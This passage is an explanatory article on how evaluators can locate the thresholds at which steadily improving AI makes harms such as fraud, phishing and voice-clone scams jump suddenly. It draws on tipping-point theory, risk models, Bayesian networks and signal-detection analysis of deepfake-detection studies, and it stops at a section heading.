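# How to find the thresholds at which steadily improving AI causes sudden harm to society

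## Why harm can jump when capability improves steadily

AI systems mostly improve gradually, but the harm people do with them can jump when a harmful activity becomes profitable. Email fraud can illustrate this with invented figures. A fraudster who researches each target and writes a separate message to each one spends $10 of labour per target and gets back $4 on average, so nobody commits this kind of fraud. Now suppose an AI system can do the same work, also for $10 at first, and its cost falls by a quarter every year. For three years, as the cost falls to $7.50, $5.63 and then $4.22, this kind of fraud stays near zero. In the fourth year the cost falls to $3.16, and each further message makes money on average.

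Capability here means how well an AI system does a given task, measured on a scale that can rise gradually. A harm threshold is the level of capability, cost or access beyond which a specified harm grows much faster than before. In the fraud example, it is a cost of $4 per target. Evaluators judge these risks for AI companies, regulators or banks. If they wait for the fraud figures to rise, they will learn about the threshold only after attackers have crossed it.

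### A jump in capability and a jump in harm

In that example, the harm jumps. Separately, a model's abilities can jump too. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives a well-known case from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI built in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80% right. Somebody who had tested only the small versions would have had little reason to expect the large one to add.

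Harm can rise suddenly even when AI improves gradually, and that is the subject here. The cost curve in the fraud example, for instance, has no jump. People often mistakenly assume that continuous progress will have continuous effects, or that a sudden rise in harm means some model made a leap.

Three conditions can make harm jump once they are met. One is indistinguishability, when people label AI-made material as fake no more often than real material. Until AI-made material reaches that point, careful viewers can find some clues, and advice about what to look for does some good. Once it does, looking harder helps nobody, and every defence that relies on looking fails at about the same time.

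Cost parity is the point at which AI achieves a result for the same cost as the human method it would replace. Once AI is cheaper, an attacker has no financial reason to hire people, and the number of attacks is no longer limited by how many people are willing to do the work. Parity does not guarantee a profit. In the fraud example, the AI matched the human cost from the start, but the fraud still lost money for three years.

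Mass access means that people without special skill, money or permission can use a capability. This can happen even if the AI doesn't improve, for example when a company cuts its price or somebody builds a simple app around an awkward tool. The capability then reaches more people, including some who already wanted to cause harm.

### Three shapes that look alike on a chart

Plot a harm against time and quite different processes will give the same picture, a flat stretch followed by a climb.

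Harm can start rising faster when an activity becomes profitable. An attacker's expected profit per target is the chance of success times the gain, minus the cost. Few people attack while that is negative, but once it is positive they start, and they attack more as the profit grows. This puts a bend in the harm curve at the threshold rather than a jump. The bend is sharp if most targets are worth about the same, because nearly all of them become worth attacking at once. It is more gradual if some victims have far more to lose than others, because attacks become profitable against the richest first and then against poorer ones.

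A steep S-curve appears where people stop being able to detect fakes. Each viewer is fooled by fakes above a certain quality, and if that level is similar for most viewers, a modest improvement fools most of them within a short time. Procedures that rely on several people can make the curve steeper. Suppose a fraudulent payment goes through only if five employees, each judging independently, accept a fake. The fraud succeeds in about 3% of attempts if each employee accepts the fake half the time, and in 59% if each accepts it 90% of the time. Making each employee 1.8 times as likely to accept the fake therefore makes the fraud about nineteen times as likely to succeed.

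A tipping point is a harm threshold beyond which the change feeds itself and is hard to reverse. The term has had a lot of loose use. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, reviewed how different sciences employ it and settled on three requirements: feedback that reinforces itself, threshold behaviour, and persistence. They express the feedback as a loop gain *g*, the amount of new change that one unit of change produces on its way round the loop:

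Δx(t + 1) = g × Δx(t)

If 100 people take up a practice and *g* is 0.8, they bring in 80 more, who bring in 64, and the practice stops spreading at 500 people in total. If *g* is 1.1, the successive waves are 110, 121 and 133, and they keep growing until something else stops them. Feedback therefore sustains the spread only if each wave is at least as large as the one before. Abrams and colleagues apply the requirements strictly, excluding smartphone adoption because it lacked a sharp threshold, even though it had network feedback and lock-in.

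Only the tipping point is inherently hard to reverse. With a kink or an S-curve, each level of the driver (such as the cost or the quality of the fakes) corresponds to one level of harm, so moving the driver back moves the harm back. Beyond a tipping point, the same conditions can support either of two stable states, depending on the system's history. Ecologists know this best from shallow lakes, which fertiliser run-off can turn from clear to murky. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, explain that restoring the conditions from just before the collapse does not bring back the clear water, because the nutrient level must first fall below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two thresholds is called hysteresis.

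Harm may persist even when its shape is reversible, because nobody can recall a cheap model once its files are public, so the driver may never retreat by itself. Defenders can still counteract it. If banks block half of the fraudulent payments in the opening example, the yield per target drops from $4 to $2, and a message costing $3.16 loses money again. Such a measure works more or less at once against a kink, but it might do very little against a change that already reinforces itself.

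### Telling the shapes apart

A chart of harm over time can't show on its own whether a jump was a shift between two stable states. Scheffer and Carpenter treat a jump in a time series as only a hint of two stable states. They treat a two-peaked distribution the same way, such as a set of Dutch ditches in which floating plants covered either very little of the water or nearly all of it. Both patterns can also appear when the conditions driving the system change suddenly, or when a system with only one stable state responds steeply to them. Statistical methods that might tell these causes apart need long records containing many shifts, which don't exist for new AI harms.

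Interventions are more informative, and Scheffer and Carpenter describe three kinds. Researchers can start similar systems in different states and see whether they stay different. Flooded gravel pits in one part of England, for example, stayed clear or murky for decades depending on how the diggers had excavated them. Researchers can also give a system one temporary shock and see whether the effect lasts. Removing fish for a while turned one of the murky pits clear for the long term. Finally, they can raise the driver, lower it again, and check whether the system retraces its path.

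All of these have rough counterparts in fraud. When police take down a criminal service for a month, researchers can check whether fraud returns to its old level afterwards or stays down. When a provider raises prices, they can check whether misuse falls along the same path it rose on. The ecological cases suggest that such checks may need to last years. Lake Zwemlust in the Netherlands stayed clear for six years after a fish removal and then began returning to its earlier state. Any system that responds slowly will also seem to show hysteresis if its driver changes quickly, which is a problem for AI because the driver usually changes quickly there.

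Distinguishing a kink from an S-curve requires other data. If profit causes the harm, it should appear first among the most valuable targets and respond to prices even when the fakes get no better. If failing detection causes the harm, it should track people's measured ability to tell fake from real, regardless of price.

A sudden harm can also have causes that long predate its visible trigger. Reef researchers had studied the Caribbean for decades, yet according to Scheffer and Carpenter, none foresaw its reefs disappearing under algae. Nutrients from the land had been feeding the algae for years while fish ate the growth. After fishing removed the fish, sea urchins took over the grazing, and then a disease killed the urchins. The disease triggered the collapse, but the nutrients and fishing had already made the reefs vulnerable. Similarly, a model release just before a wave of fraud could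 be the last in a long series of events that nobody was tracking.

Thresholds also move. Abrams and colleagues stress that each one depends on several conditions at once, so a region of the Amazon might survive 50% deforestation in one climate and collapse at 20% in another. They also describe systems that tip because conditions change faster than the system can adapt, when a slower change of the same size would have done no lasting damage. For AI harms, a number like "$4 per target" therefore holds only for a given set of bank checks, laws and habits, and the speed of improvement can matter as well as the level of capability.

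Researchers differ on where the burden of proof lies. Abrams and colleagues want evidence of all three properties before anyone says "tipping point". Scheffer and Carpenter suggest that it is more dangerous to assume a single stable state when there are two, since people will then expect to undo the damage easily. Both seem right for different purposes. Evaluators describing a jump should call it a harm threshold until there is evidence about whether it can be reversed, but when deciding how early to act, they should allow for the possibility that it can't.

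### One person in a crowd of 100

The classic small model of a change that feeds itself comes from sociology. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, considered people facing a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to join a riot, and gave each of them a personal threshold: the number of others who must join before that person will. (This threshold belongs to an individual, whereas a harm threshold belongs to a society.)

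In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. This threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for another, 2 for the next, and so on up to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person at 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person at 2, and the process continues until all 100 are rioting. If the person at 1 is replaced by a second person at 2, the person at 0 still breaks the window, but nobody joins because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters. This replacement raises the average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51, but it reduces the riot from 100 people to one.

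Let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and F(x) the share whose thresholds are at or below x. Then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter used this rule to show how much luck can matter. If crowds of 100 are drawn at random from one large city in which every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common, about half of them will produce no rioters or just one.

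Such an even spread of thresholds is artificial, and Granovetter also tried a bell curve, where he kept the average threshold at 25 and varied only the standard deviation. As the standard deviation rises smoothly, the final number of rioters climbs slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. At that point each additional rioter brings in about one more, which is the loop gain of 1 from the definition of a tipping point. The arithmetic also implies that if the standard deviation then fell back to 12, nearly 100 people would keep rioting, because their number would still exceed almost everyone's threshold.

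The model suits harms in which people copy each other. Some online sellers might post AI-written fake reviews only once enough of their rivals do, and a cheaper tool would lower all of their thresholds slightly. But Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that Granovetter's article contains no empirical test, and their simulations show that its best-known result is fragile. When simulated people followed their thresholds strictly and the bell curve of thresholds was at its critical spread, a quarter of the crowds of 100 reached almost full participation and the rest stalled. When people departed from their thresholds at random about 3% of the time on average, all of the crowds reached full participation within 25 steps. Only small groups, of about ten people, stayed hard to predict.

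For a harm spread over millions of people, then, looking for the one pivotal person seems pointless. An evaluator would want to know the distribution of thresholds, and the part of Granovetter's result to take seriously is the jump at the critical spread. The randomness also had a less welcome effect in some of the simulated crowds with too few instigators, where stray individual acts started cascades that strict thresholds would have prevented.

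### A simulated threshold for human skill

An AI example with a similar feedback comes from Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. Their worry is that people who hand work to AI lose the skill to do it, which gives them more reason to hand work over. They follow two quantities between 0 and 1, human skill H and the share of work delegated D, at a fixed level of AI capability K. Skill changes according to

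dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning, which needs practice (1 − D) and some existing skill (H plus a small constant ε). The second represents forgetting through disuse. In a companion equation, delegation grows when K exceeds H, and grows faster when other people are delegating too.

Park and colleagues ran this with 100 simulated people at 50 levels of K from 0.50 to 0.99, repeating each level 50 times. Average skill settled above 0.80 when K was below 0.80. It settled at 0.594 when K was 0.85, at 0.162 when K was 0.90, and at 0.045 when K was 0.95. Skill fell most steeply around a K of 0.85, which they call the critical capability. That point ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 when they changed the rates of learning and forgetting, the social pressure, and the range of tasks AI could do.

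A simulation like this can show that modest assumptions are enough to produce a sudden drop. In this one, skills need practice and fade without it, and a steady rise in K still ends in collapse. The simulation can also indicate what to measure, such as whether skill recovers after people lose access to the AI. It should recover if it simply decays, but in this model people who have fallen far enough barely recover. The simulation also allows rough comparisons between remedies. At a K of 0.90, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised final skill from 0.159 to 0.305.

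The model can't show that a sudden collapse would happen in the real world, or that the threshold is 0.85. Park and colleagues call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis" and note that the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the sudden collapse. Even the support for the rates is weak, because they set each one from a single figure, such as the 17% drop in unaided exam scores among students who had practised with GPT-4, and one adjustable number can always match one figure. Their model also closely fits school mathematics scores from 15 countries, but the driver in that exercise was internet adoption. The average score also fell gradually, from 500 to 472 over 19 years, so the fit can't confirm a sudden collapse.

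The location of the threshold is even less certain. In the underlying equations, the fully skilled state stays stable until K reaches 1. The simulation's threshold is 0.85 because random events push people out of that state sooner, so the figure depends on how much randomness the modellers put in. To connect K with real systems, Park and colleagues divide AI scores on four professional tests by human expert scores, which puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 at 0.96 in April 2025. By that measure, AI had already passed the threshold by March 2023. They concede that test scores probably overstate practical competence. Evaluators should not use 0.85 as a warning level.

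### How common are thresholds?

Most of the argument about sudden jumps concerns capability. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued that general performance improves smoothly with scale, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. Besides the arithmetic case, they cite Gopher, a DeepMind model tested on a broad range of knowledge and language questions. It scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters, where guessing would give 25%, and 60% at 280 billion. They compare predicting particular abilities to predicting the weather on a single day, which is harder than predicting a seasonal average. Their examples are now old, and some compare models of very different sizes with little in between.

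In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not make large jumps relative to the computing power, data and research effort that go into them. They argue that big discontinuities are historically rare in technologies that many people are working to improve, that scores averaged over many tasks are fairly predictable, and that even on single tasks a model almost never goes from guessing to above 90% in one step of scaling. They add that some reported jumps come from pass-or-fail scoring. They find threshold effects the most compelling argument against their view, but reply that other fields have such effects too and progress there has rarely been discontinuous. They therefore expect the impact of crossing thresholds to be minimal.

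This seems well supported as a claim about general capability, and it doesn't really conflict with Ganguli and colleagues, who also found a smooth general trend. But it does not carry over to harm. Part of the reasoning is that when one sub-problem is suddenly solved, the others remain as bottlenecks and still limit overall progress. A harm can have bottlenecks too, and while several remain, progress on one of them changes little. When only one remains, steady progress on it is enough to make the harm possible. In the opening example, cost was the only remaining barrier to the fraud. Nobody seems to have estimated a base rate for jumps in harm like the one Shah and colleagues cite for technology.

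If capability improves smoothly as inputs increase, evaluators can extrapolate the trend when looking for harm thresholds. But the improvement could still be fast. If AI speeds up AI research, capability could rise a great deal in a few months without departing from the smooth trend. Someone outside the company may also discover a technique that gets much more out of a model already in public use. Many people would then gain, all at once, abilities that no safety test had covered.

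## Choosing a harm and finding the step that can switch

Nobody can find the threshold for a worry as broad as "AI will make fraud worse", because it doesn't specify which fraud, who commits it or what holds them back now. An evaluator has to turn it into a risk model, which is a chain of steps from an AI capability to a harm, with a probability or quantity attached to each step. One of those steps may be keeping the harm small today, and a modest improvement in AI could be enough to overcome it. Such a step works like a switch, because progress on the other steps has little effect until this one is overcome. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives a practical reason to look for it: if one capability makes a whole route to harm possible, defenders can concentrate on that capability.

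### Picking a harm that someone can count

In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) suggest looking for possible harms by asking specialists, studying past misuse of related technology, working through published lists of risks, following policymakers' concerns and searching important systems for weak points. No method guarantees a complete list, and they accept that an assessment covers only the misuses somebody has thought of.

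Choosing from the list is harder. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) narrowed combinations of attacker, target and method down to nine scenarios. They favoured attacks that were already common, dropped unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, and kept only those where they expected AI to help noticeably. The preference for common attacks is a problem when looking for thresholds, because it would probably have excluded the tailored email fraud in the opening example, which stayed near zero until the year it became profitable. Better candidates are harms that people already commit against the few victims worth the effort, and that would spread if less effort were needed.

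Next, the evaluator words the harm as a question whose answer is a number. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) has a template with four slots: a population, an event that happens to its members, a result and a period. One of its questions is how many financial firms with at least 1,000 employees suffer a data breach from an AI-enabled attack per calendar year. This question can't be fully answered, because no public source has complete data on such attacks. An evaluator who finds that out early can choose a harm with better records or start collecting the missing data.

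The evaluator also needs to write down who would cause the harm, what they can already do without AI, which obstacle AI removes and which obstacles remain. People often skip the comparison with no AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, found that most AI companies' safety frameworks compare a new model with earlier AI. Each model may then seem to add little, even if the models together have changed a great deal.

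### Four factors, and the one that often jumps

Murray and colleagues estimate the yearly damage in each of their scenarios from four factors:

harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × loss per success

This is only multiplication, but the factors differ in how much room they have to grow and in how suddenly they can do it.

An attack's chance of success can't exceed 1, and it usually changes gradually, or along a steep S-curve where people can no longer detect fakes. If several steps must all work, the overall chance is the product of each step's chance of working, given that the earlier steps worked. Perfecting a step that already works with probability *p* multiplies the total by at most 1/*p*. If the step works 80% of the time, AI can increase the harm by no more than a quarter. If it works 1% of the time, AI could in principle multiply the harm by 100, so the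 steps to examine first are the ones that nearly always fail now.

Alternative routes weaken this effect. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give the case of an attacker who can enter a network either by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw:

chance of entry = 1 − (1 − *p*(deception)) × (1 − *p*(flaw))

If deception works half the time and exploiting the flaw works 10% of the time, the attacker gets in 55% of the time. Doubling the chance of exploiting the flaw to 20% raises that to only 60%.

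What the victim can pay also limits the loss per successful attack. That loss tends to change gradually, but it could rise suddenly if AI let the same attackers take on richer and better-defended victims. Murray and colleagues looked for this in ransomware, where criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. In their models, AI increased the number of attackers targeting small companies but added hardly any against large ones.

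The number of actors can jump when many people gain access to a tool, but only if they want to commit the crime. Easier tools don't necessarily change how many people want to.

Attempts per actor can jump because of profit, as in the opening example, or because software removes a limit on labour. Someone who can talk to only 20 potential victims a day might use software to talk to 20,000. Few probabilities can grow a thousandfold, and most victims don't have enough savings for the loss per victim to grow that much.

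The best available estimates don't support this argument, however. Attempts per actor were not the largest source of change in any of the nine models that Murray and colleagues built. The estimators reasoned that more attempts attract more police attention and that attackers lack the infrastructure to make them. Both reasons are plausible, and they suggest that if labour no longer limited attempts, something else might. Still, the estimates are weak evidence. Most came from a language model playing five invented experts. In the one scenario that human experts also judged, the language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attempts, were up to 70% lower than theirs. The total number of attacks (actors times attempts) did rise in most of the models, and it rose most for phishing and data theft. For any harm, then, the evaluator should ask what would limit the number of attempts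 if labour cost nothing.

The factors also affect each other. If scam calls increase fiftyfold, people will hear about them and the chance of success will fall, so changing one factor while holding the others fixed gives an upper estimate.

### Ladders and gates

Finding which obstacle is keeping a factor low takes more than the formula. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, offers a scheme for this in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (August 2026). A gate is the point beyond which a specified harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specified actor. Its height represents how hard the outcome is to achieve, not how bad it would be. A ladder is the expertise and resources the actor can use to reach the gate, such as money, materials, staff or an audience. Every actor starts with some rungs and AI adds others,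 so the same model can bring a well-equipped laboratory up to a gate and leave a novice far below it.

Musheno lists six things that an evaluation should measure:

1. which harmful outcome is meant, and where its threshold lies
2. who the actor is, and which rungs that actor already has
3. which bottleneck the model eases or takes away
4. how much faster, larger, more dependable or better hidden the harm becomes, and how much less skill it takes
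5. what people must still do themselves, and which physical limits still apply
6. whether defenders can use the same capability

Two biology studies show why the fifth matters. Musheno cites one in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work. Models had made one step easier, but participants still couldn't reliably finish the whole process. Newer models might help more, but a written test alone would not show whether they do.

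The scheme suits rare and catastrophic harms, where a single actor getting through the gate is enough to cause the harm. It fits common crime less well. Almost anybody with a telephone could attempt a phone scam decades ago, so most people are already past that gate, and the effort each victim takes is the main limit on the harm. For such crimes it makes more sense to place the gate at a scale, such as one person running 1,000 conversations a day at a profit. Goldstein and Sastry make a related distinction between plausibility (whether a system can do the harmful thing at all), performance (how well and how cheaply it does it, compared with the alternatives) and observed use (whether people use it that way). For common crimes, the threshold usually lies in performance, so showing that an AI system deceived somebody once does little to locate it.

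### Berkeley's network for phishing

A ladder puts the steps in a single line, but in most crimes one factor influences several others. For example, better AI writing makes fraudulent emails more convincing, and may also change who sends them and how defenders respond. Jackson and colleagues propose representing these influences with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them.

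Each variable is a node with a set of possible states, whose probabilities add up to 1. An arrow from one node to another means that the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second. Nodes with no incoming arrows get starting probabilities. Every other node gets a table of the probabilities of its states for each combination of states of the nodes that feed into it.

Their worked example is phishing, in which attackers send messages that trick people into revealing information or opening something harmful. Its nodes include how credible the lure is, how well the AI writes, the type of attacker, what share of phishing the defences detect, and how quickly defenders adapt. The outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

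A cut-down version with invented numbers can show how such a network behaves. Suppose a company's filter lets through 20% of phishing emails, regardless of quality, and 30% of the emails that attackers send are convincing. Employees open 40% of the convincing ones that reach them and 10% of the clumsy ones. The chance that an employee opens a given phishing email is then

0.2 × (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.038

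or 3.8%. If tests of a new model suggest that 80% of lures will soon be convincing, the evaluator changes that one node and the outcome rises to 6.8%. Updating also works backwards, from effects to causes. If the company learns only that an employee opened a phishing email, the probability that the email was a convincing one goes from 30% to 63%.

To find the node that matters most, the evaluator does a sensitivity analysis, varying one node at a time across its plausible range and seeing how much the outcome changes. Varying the share of convincing lures from 10% to 90% moves the outcome from 2.6% to 7.4%. Varying the share that the filter lets through from 5% to 50% moves the outcome from about 1% to 9.5%. The filter matters more in this company, so better data on filters would be more useful than another test of AI writing. However, this ranking depends on the choice of ranges.

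The node with the most influence on the outcome may not be the one that switches. In this kind of network, changing one starting probability while holding the other numbers fixed changes the outcome's probability linearly, so this sort of sensitivity analysis can't reveal a jump. An evaluator has to build one into the network. The jump could go where a measured capability is converted into a probability, for example at the writing quality where readers stop noticing anything wrong. It could also go in a node for the attacker's decision to send more emails. Jackson and colleagues mention a node for growth in phishing volume, which probably deserves the most attention because an outcome defined for one employee and one email covers only the chance of success.

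The larger limitation is the difficulty of estimating the probabilities that go into the network. Jackson and colleagues call the networks they have built so far "toy" models and say that no standard method exists for translating test results into probabilities. For example, they cite a test in which the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of phishing emails without a false alarm. That result helps in estimating the detection node, but somebody still has to guess how many companies run such a filter and how attackers would respond to it.

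In some areas there is little or no incident data on AI-enabled attacks, so most of the probabilities linking AI capability to attackers' behaviour would have to come from expert judgment for now. An evaluator can treat each expert estimate as a small set of data and update it with real cases. If an expert puts a probability at 30% and the evaluator counts that as 50 observations, then 50 real cases with 30 successes would move the estimate to 45%. As more real cases are collected, they gradually outweigh the expert's estimate. Jackson and colleagues also warn that security companies may overstate phishing to increase demand for their products, and that no objective data exist for checking whether a network puts an intolerable risk in the right place.

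Even so, a network like this seems worth drawing, because two evaluators who disagree about phishing can at least use it to find which number they disagree on.

### A phone call in a relative's voice

In what the FBI calls a "distress scam", a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a family member in an emergency and asks for money at once. The security news site SecureWorld, in *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*, puts reported losses from the scam at more than $5 million for that year, and adds that callers have moved beyond grandparents to impersonate a wider range of relatives and friends. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) puts losses across all complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center at more than $20 billion, so this scam accounted for roughly one dollar in 4,000. Actual losses from the scam are probably higher, because some victims never report it or never learn that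 the voice was a clone. The harm is still small, but many people would expect it to grow, which makes it a good candidate for this kind of analysis.

The countable question could be how many American adults send money each year after a call in a relative's cloned voice, and how much they lose. The actor is someone who already runs phone scams and has a way to collect the money. Without AI, that person can already pose as a grandchild on a bad line, so the baseline is not zero. AI removes the need to sound like the relative, and it may also remove the need for a human caller. The scammer still has to find a recording of the relative's voice and the right person to call, get past any checks the family makes, and move the money.

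| Step in the chain | Could it switch? | Test that would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scammers | Yes, if ordinary apps make cloning easy | Share of unskilled volunteers who can clone a consenting speaker's voice, with the time and cost |
| Calls per scammer | Yes, if software can prepare the call and hold the conversation | Minutes of human work and total cost per call, in a simulation with volunteers |
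| The relative believes the voice | Yes, at indistinguishability | Volunteers judge real and cloned calls from people they know well |
| The relative doesn't check | Mostly gradual | Drills with consenting families, and surveys of how many have a code word |
| The payment goes through | Gradual, unless banks change their rules | Share of attempted scam payments that banks stop |
| Loss per victim | Gradual | Average loss in police and bank records |

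Most public discussion is about the voice. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* reports that the median participant judged a real recording and a clone to be the same person in 83% of trials, compared with 100% for two real recordings of one speaker and 11% for two different but similar speakers. If 83% held for real calls, a perfect clone could only raise it to 100%, which would multiply the harm by at most 1.2, so the voice could not be the step that switches.

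But it may not hold for voices the listener knows. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, another listening study, used voices that its listeners didn't know, and it notes that people have detailed and robust memories of the voices of partners and friends. A clone that convinces strangers could fail to convince the speaker's mother, in which case this step could still switch. The test in the table therefore needs volunteers who know the speaker.

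The test also needs to measure whether listeners recognise the relative, because the scam depends mainly on that and not on whether they can tell that a recording is AI-generated. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a review, reports that the same listeners accepted a clone as the same person about 80% of the time but correctly identified a recording as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. The experiment in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) is closer to a real call because its human and AI voices read identical scam scripts with urgency and pauses. However, its participants knew that some of the voices were artificial, unlike a frightened parent.

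Family checks are a different sort of obstacle because they can work no matter how good the fake voice is. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study with blind and low-vision people, one participant knew of older adults who had received fake emergency calls in AI-generated voices, and her family then agreed on code words. Such habits spread one household at a time, so this step is likely to change gradually, in the defenders' favour.

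Invented numbers help compare the candidates. Suppose 1,000 scammers each make 2,000 calls a year, one call in 1,000 succeeds, and the average loss is $3,000. The yearly harm is $6 million. If half of the relatives currently believe the voice, a perfect clone would convince all of them and double the harm to $12 million. If software instead lets each scammer make 50 times as many calls, the harm rises to $300 million if nothing else changes. Other things would change, but even if warnings and call-blocking cut the success rate by 90%, the harm would be $30 million, five times the starting figure.

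On these assumptions, calls per scammer is the strongest candidate for the switch, and the tests to run first are those for human minutes and cost per call. The average call brings in $3, so scammers profit only if calls cost less than that on average. If the tests show that software can already hold the conversation for less than $3 and the number of calls still isn't rising, something else is limiting it. The next things to check would be the last steps, where scammers have to collect the money and get it past the banks.

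## Testing whether people can still tell fake from real

A cloned voice becomes much more useful to a scammer once relatives can't tell it from the real one. To see how near that point is, researchers give people a mix of real and AI-made material and ask which is which. Headlines usually report the share of fakes that people caught, but that figure alone can't show whether they could tell fake from real.

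The share of fakes a viewer catches does not by itself show whether they can tell fake from real. Three hypothetical viewers each watch 100 real clips and 100 fakes. The first calls every clip fake and catches all the fakes, the second calls every clip real and catches none, and the third tosses a coin and catches about half. None of them can tell fake from real, since each is just as likely to call a real clip fake as a fake clip.

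Psychologists deal with this problem through signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to distinguish two things from a general habit of giving one answer. The measure of ability is sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(share of fakes called fake) − z(share of real items called fake)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The theory assumes that every clip gives the viewer some impression of fakeness, and that these impressions form one bell curve for real clips and another of the same width for fakes. The viewer answers "fake" whenever the impression passes a personal cut-off. A suspicious viewer has a lower cut-off, which raises both shares but does not change d′, because d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves.

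Viewers with no bias towards either answer would label 50% of clips correctly at a d′ of 0, 69% at 1, 84% at 2 and 93% at 3. Fakes are therefore indistinguishable from real clips when d′ is near zero, whatever share of the fakes viewers label correctly. d′ is negative when people call real material fake more often than they call AI-made material fake.

### The DF26 experiment

In *DF26* (2026), Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues collected 271 real clips of a single person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, and used seven video generators to make 2,420 synthetic versions. All seven generated video from a written description of the real scene (text-to-video), and three also generated video from the first frame of the real clip (image-to-video).

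The volunteers in the human test were mostly students at technical universities. In each session, a volunteer labelled 30 clips, 10 from the new collection and 20 from two older ones. Half of the clips were fake, but nobody told the volunteers the proportion. Every clip was silent and lasted five seconds, and volunteers could replay it up to ten times. There were 232 sessions. The researchers did not record identities, so they estimated the number of participants, 118, from the timing of the sessions.

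Participants recognised 76.0% of the real clips and 52.6% of the fakes. Shykula and colleagues describe the second figure as "barely above chance", which is true if chance means 50%. But these participants called only 24.0% of real clips fake, so if they had been unable to tell the difference, they would have called about 24% of the fakes fake too. Their sensitivity was

d′ = z(0.526) − z(0.240) = 0.065 + 0.706 ≈ 0.77

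This sensitivity is weak but well above zero, and the paper's subtitle, *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, is too strong for the collection as a whole. (The published counts for individual generators add up to 51.1% rather than 52.6%, which would make d′ about 0.73.) The new clips were clearly harder than the old ones. The same participants reached a d′ of about 1.35 on one older collection and 1.13 on the other.

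Detection also varied widely between generators. Participants called 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 fake, for a d′ of 1.43. For image-to-video clips from LTX 2.3, which Lightricks released in March 2026, the figures were 25.2% and 0.04. Shykula and colleagues rightly compare the 25.2% with the 24.0% of real clips that participants called fake, rather than with the accuracy expected from guessing. They conclude that people treated the LTX clips much as they treated genuine footage.

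Starting from a real frame may make a fake video harder to catch, since the frame supplies a genuine face, room and lighting. Participants caught 45.4% of the clips that LTX made from text alone. Alibaba's Wan 2.2 showed the same pattern, with participants catching 33.6% of the clips made from an image and 52.1% of those made from text. For Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5, the two rates were about equal.

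### How sure the LTX result is

Participants judged the LTX image-to-video clips only 107 times, and answered "fake" 27 times. The standard error of that share is

√(0.252 × 0.748 / 107) ≈ 0.042

which gives a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, or a range from 17% to 33%. After allowing for the smaller uncertainty in the rate for real clips, which rests on 1,150 answers, d′ could lie anywhere between about −0.23 and 0.31. The true range is probably wider, because the calculation treats all answers as independent when some came from the same person. There is also a selection effect. LTX image-to-video had the lowest detection rate of ten combinations of generator and method, and the lowest of ten noisy results is likely to be low partly by luck.

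An ordinary significance test would show no significant difference between 25.2% and 24.0%. That is weak evidence that no difference exists, because a study this small would miss a real difference about two times in three if the true d′ were 0.2.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first decides the largest difference that would not matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. Suppose the limits are a d′ of 0.2 in either direction. At the upper limit, viewers who call 24% of real clips fake would call 31% of fake clips fake. In the usual procedure, which combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval has to fit between −0.2 and 0.2. For LTX it runs from about −0.19 to 0.27, so the test fails. It would have passed with limits of 0.3 in either direction, so evaluators need to fix the limits before they see any data.

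The study would have needed about 620 independent answers on LTX clips to have an 80% chance of passing at 0.2 if the true d′ were zero. Until somebody collects that many, an evaluator can say that LTX image-to-video is close to indistinguishable from real video for short, silent clips of people talking, but not that it is indistinguishable.

### Generators that people prefer and generators that fool them

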